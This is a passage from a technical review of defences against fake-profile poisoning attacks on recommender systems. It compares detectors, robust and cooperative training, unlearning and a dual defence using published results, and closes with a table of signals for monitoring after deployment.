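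The same detector is less precise when fakes are rarer, so a low share of fakes favours robust training or reduced weights. A high share favours removal, because robust training leaves every fake profile in the data. Staff can estimate the share by examining a random sample of accounts, but if they wrongly judge 1% of genuine users to be fake, a service with no fakes will appear to have 1%.

Fakes can make up a far larger share of a single item's users than of all users. Suppose 300 fakes and 20 genuine users have used an obscure item. A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag, on average, 270 of the fakes and 0.2 genuine users. Looking for suspicious items first can therefore give high precision even when fakes are rare on the service as a whole. The operator should check that the false-positive rate is not higher among people with unusual tastes.

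### Mistakes, retraining and the harm to prevent

If removing a genuine user harms a service nine times as much as leaving a fake in place, removal is worthwhile only for accounts that are at least 90% likely to be fake. Such a high threshold favours robust training, which doesn't single out any users, or giving suspicious accounts less weight. If a flag only keeps a user's history out of the next training run, mistakes do less harm and the operator can flag more accounts.

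Both defences usually take effect only when the recommender is retrained. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommenders serve millions of users. The companies' models reflected data-deletion requests only after weekly or monthly retraining, and a training run could take up to a day. Adversarial training could fit a weekly schedule even if it tripled the length of a one-day run. On a monthly schedule, if a detector found an attack the day after a run, the fake profiles would still influence the model for weeks. The operator would need a faster response, such as keeping the target item out of recommendations while staff investigate.

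Unlearning is another defence, which alters a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data without full retraining. Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on spam equal to 1% of the training data. On RSC15, a set of online shopping sessions, the SCIF method matched the ranking accuracy of a retrained model. Four others lost between 21% and nearly 100% of that accuracy, and two did not produce a stable model. These tests measured ordinary accuracy, so they don't show whether unlearning removes a promoted item from users' lists.

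If the operator fears that an attacker will promote one item, it can start from that item and examine the accounts behind its rise. Most evidence for VAT also concerns promotion, and Zhang and colleagues found that it beat the other defences on Gowalla even when the attacker promoted popular items. An untargeted attack, which worsens recommendations overall, gives a detector no target item to start from, and this favours robust training. PORE's guarantee covers untargeted attacks, and the theory behind PamaCF concerns recommendation error, which these attacks are meant to increase. However, the VAT experiments did not include an untargeted attack.

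Many services will get mixed answers about which defence to use. For example, a marketplace might have few confirmed fakes, estimate that 1% of its profiles are fake, retrain weekly and have sellers who promote their own goods. It could use CBS to find suspicious accounts, have staff check those linked to fast-rising items, and use VAT to limit the damage from fakes that both missed.

### What a combination adds

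Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and a detector removes 900 of the fakes. The remaining 100 equal about 0.1% of the 99,000 genuine users, so robust training has to handle an attack budget of 0.1% instead of 1%. With robust training, the detector also no longer has to catch every fake, so the operator can require stronger evidence before flagging an account, and fewer genuine users lose their influence by mistake.

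Combining the two defences may leave more of an attack's effect than multiplying their separate results suggests. If the detector leaves 10% of the fakes and robust training alone leaves 52% of an attack's effect, multiplying gives about 5%. However, the fakes that remain are the ones that look most genuine to the detector, rather than a random tenth of the original group, and robust training may also be less effective against them.

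In an invented example, 900 fake profiles have crude, random histories and 100 carefully imitate genuine users. Each crude fake adds 1 unit to the target item's promotion, and each careful one adds 4 because it shares more items with real people. Robust training prevents 60% of the crude fakes' effect but only 20% of the careful fakes'. The detector finds all the crude fakes and none of the careful ones.

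| Defence | Effect of crude fakes | Effect of careful fakes | Total | Share of original effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 400 | 1,300 | 100% |
| Detector | 0 | 400 | 400 | 31% |
| Robust training | 360 | 320 | 680 | 52% |
| Both | 0 | 320 | 320 | 25% |

The combination leaves 25% of the attack's effect, five times the 5% estimate. Multiplying the two measured effects, 31% and 52%, gives 16%, which is still too low. Finding the true figure requires testing the two defences together. Swarup and colleagues' results support the assumption about detection, since their detectors found simple fakes almost perfectly but could not tell copies from genuine users. The researchers did not measure how strongly the copies promoted the target items.

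An attack's effect also may not be proportional to its budget. In *A Dual Defense Design Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Dang, Nanda and colleagues (2025) attacked undefended recommenders with budgets from 0.5% to 5%. When they promoted unpopular items, ten times as many fakes produced a target hit ratio 29 times as high on MovieLens-100K and 13 times as high on Last.fm, a music data set. In those cases, removing 90% of the fakes could prevent more than 90% of the harm, whereas in the worked example at the start, the first fake did the most harm.

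Even 0.1% is not necessarily safe, because IndirectAD still promoted its target item at that level. Mao and colleagues leave the question of whether robust training can stop such small attacks to future work.

### Cooperative training

*Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* describes Triple Cooperative Defense, the method with three recommenders mentioned earlier, as a combination of data processing and robust training. The data processing consists of adding predicted ratings, and the method never scores or removes an account. Cheng and colleagues class it as a hybrid, along with GraphRfi and a 2019 method that passes the results of clustering to a matrix factorisation model. The full procedure has five steps:

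1. Train three matrix factorisation models on the same ratings for a few rounds.
2. For each empty cell of the matrix, take the predictions of two models and round them to whole stars.
3. If the two rounded ratings agree, add that rating to the third model's training data.
4. Train the third model on the real and added ratings.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with each model in turn, then use one of the three to make recommendations.

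Predictions of 3.8 and 4.2 both round to 4, so the third model receives a rating of 4. Predictions of 3.4 and 3.6 are closer together but round to different ratings, so the third model receives no rating.

The predicted ratings are meant to dilute the fake ones. On MovieLens-1M, a 3% budget gives about 181 fake users, far more than the number of genuine ratings an unpopular item has, but predicted ratings that all three models agree on for a few thousand genuine users would outnumber the fakes. This works only if those predictions are reasonable. The models learn from the same poisoned data, so they may all predict high ratings for the target item from every user.

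The next table gives the share of users who had an unpopular target item in their top 50 recommendations. TNA computes its profiles to sway the most influential users. CoAttack computes all the fake profiles together while it trains a substitute recommender. GCoAttack does the same but also runs cooperative training on the substitute, so it adapts to the whole defence.

| Data and attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Cooperative training |
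|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, TNA | 41.5% | 51.5% | 0.2% |
| MovieLens-100K, GCoAttack | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.7% |
| MovieLens-1M, TNA | 94.9% | 95.0% | 2.9% |
| MovieLens-1M, CoAttack | 99.0% | 99.3% | 80.5% |
| MovieLens-1M, GCoAttack | 99.8% | 99.7% | 86.4% |

Cooperative training withstood the adapted attack on MovieLens-100K but largely failed against it on MovieLens-1M. CoAttack reached 80.5% without knowing about the defence, so adaptation was not the main reason for the failure. One possible cause is that the researchers saved time by using only 20% of the agreed ratings on MovieLens-1M, whereas they used all of them on MovieLens-100K.

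With randomly chosen targets on MovieLens-1M, the defence made GCoAttack more successful. The target hit ratio rose to 36.6% from either 26.6% or 30.0%, as the published tables give different undefended figures. The high average reductions quoted earlier do not show these failures. *Towards Robust Recommender Systems via Triple Cooperative Defense* reported the same averages in 2022, before the tests included CoAttack and GCoAttack.

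Cooperative training improved ordinary accuracy. On MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio for the top 50 rose from about 24% without an attack or a defence to 32% with cooperative training under attack.

No ablation (a test that removes one part of a method at a time) shows which parts of the design are necessary. The researchers found that adding a larger share of agreed ratings gave better protection. With none added, the three models never interact, so each is an undefended recommender. A more useful test would let a single model generate ratings for itself. If that worked as well, the operator could do without the other two models.

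The number of empty cells also limits the method. MovieLens-1M has about 21 million of them, compared with one million ratings. A service with 100,000 users and 100,000 items would have nearly ten billion, so it would have to sample a tiny fraction of them.

### The dual defence

Dang and colleagues combine a change to the recommender's training with a detector. The recommender is NeuMF, which joins matrix factorisation to a neural network. Its loss includes L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, with some random noise. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit any part of the data too closely but, unlike adversarial training, does not involve searching for harmful perturbations.

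The detector takes the histories of trusted genuine users and converts them into short lists of numbers with Word2Vec, a technique that gives similar numbers to words used in similar contexts. One generative adversarial network produces additional genuine-looking profiles, and another learns to distinguish real profiles from generated ones. The detector labels accounts that score below a threshold as fake.

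With a 5% budget and unpopular targets, the penalty cut the target hit ratio on MovieLens-100K from 2.06% to 0.21% (from about 19 people to 2). On Last.fm, it cut the ratio only from 1.61% to 1.08% (from about 30 people to 20). HINT, an existing defence that adds helpful noise to influential training examples, did better on Last.fm at a 3% budget. The penalty hardly affected ordinary accuracy, changing NDCG by less than 0.002 on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and Last.fm.

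These effects are small in absolute terms, and some of the figures conflict. For a 1% attack on MovieLens-100K, the hit ratio with the penalty is 0.02% in one table and 0.06% in another that seems to report the same test. Both correspond to less than one person per target item.

The detector had an accuracy and a recall of about 90%, compared with an accuracy of about 70% for an older method based on ratings. If accuracy and recall are both 90%, the false-positive rate must be about 10%. On the service with 1,000 fakes among 100,000 accounts, such a detector would remove 900 fakes and 9,900 genuine users. The remaining budget would be about 0.1%, as in the earlier calculation, but the recommender would lose a tenth of its genuine data.

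Dang and colleagues never report the target hit ratio with both the penalty and the detector in use. They measured promotion with the penalty and detection with the detector. The study they call an ablation varies the number of fake profiles and the length of the recommendation list, without removing either part. We therefore don't know whether both parts are needed, or whether the detector's false alarms would cancel the benefit.

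The attacker also did not adapt to the whole defence. The equations include the penalty in the attacker's simulated recommender, so the attacker may have accounted for it when creating the fake profiles, but none of the attacks was designed to evade the detector. Dang and colleagues point out that attackers could evade the older detector by changing how they create fake users.

### Monitoring after deployment

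An operator can't observe recall on a live service, but several indirect signals can reveal that a defence has stopped working.

| Signal | Failure it may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An obscure item suddenly enters many more lists | Fakes passed the detector and robust training did not contain them | Promotion of an item that was already popular |
| More flagged users appeal successfully | The detector flags more genuine users | Mistakes that users never notice |
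| Detector scores drift | The threshold no longer suits current behaviour | Fakes that closely copy genuine users |
| Accuracy on held-out data falls | An untargeted attack, or a defence that is too strong | Most promotion attacks |

For the item check, the operator can count how many users' recommendation lists contain each item before and after every training run. A rise from 5 lists to 300 deserves attention, though the item may be genuinely popular. If the service has 40,000 items and staff examine the 0.1% with the largest increases, they check 40 items per run.

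Dividing successful appeals by total flags gives a minimum for the share of flags that were mistakes. Suppose a service flags 2,000 accounts, 100 users appeal and 60 succeed. At least 3% of the flags were mistakes, but the 60% success rate is weak evidence about the 1,900 users who did not appeal. If the number of successful appeals triples while the number of flags stays the same, the detector has probably become less precise. Users have no reason to appeal if the service reduces their weight without telling them, so staff should also review a random sample of flagged accounts.

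Score drift is easier to interpret if the operator separates old accounts from new ones. When established accounts start to receive more suspicious scores, genuine behaviour has probably changed, perhaps because of a holiday or a new range of products. The old threshold will then flag too many genuine users. A change confined to new accounts is more likely to be caused by an attack.

Stable detector scores do not prove that a recommender is safe. In the experiments by Swarup and colleagues, the average gap between the detector's predicted probabilities and the actual share of fakes was 0.6 percentage points for the simple attacks and 37 points for copied profiles. One version of the detector also learned to produce a confidence score for its own judgements. This score averaged 0.39 for the simple attacks, 0.69 for a harder attack that the detector could still detect, and 0.55 for copied profiles,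 where the detector did no better than chance. Because the score was higher for copied profiles than for the simple attacks, an operator monitoring it would not have seen the failure.

The operator can check the detector more directly by adding simulated fake profiles, including copies of real histories, to a copy of the data before each training run. The operator then records how many fakes the detector finds and how many users' recommendation lists the target item enters. If the detector finds a smaller share of the same kinds of fakes than in the previous run, it has deteriorated, even if the scores of live accounts look normal.
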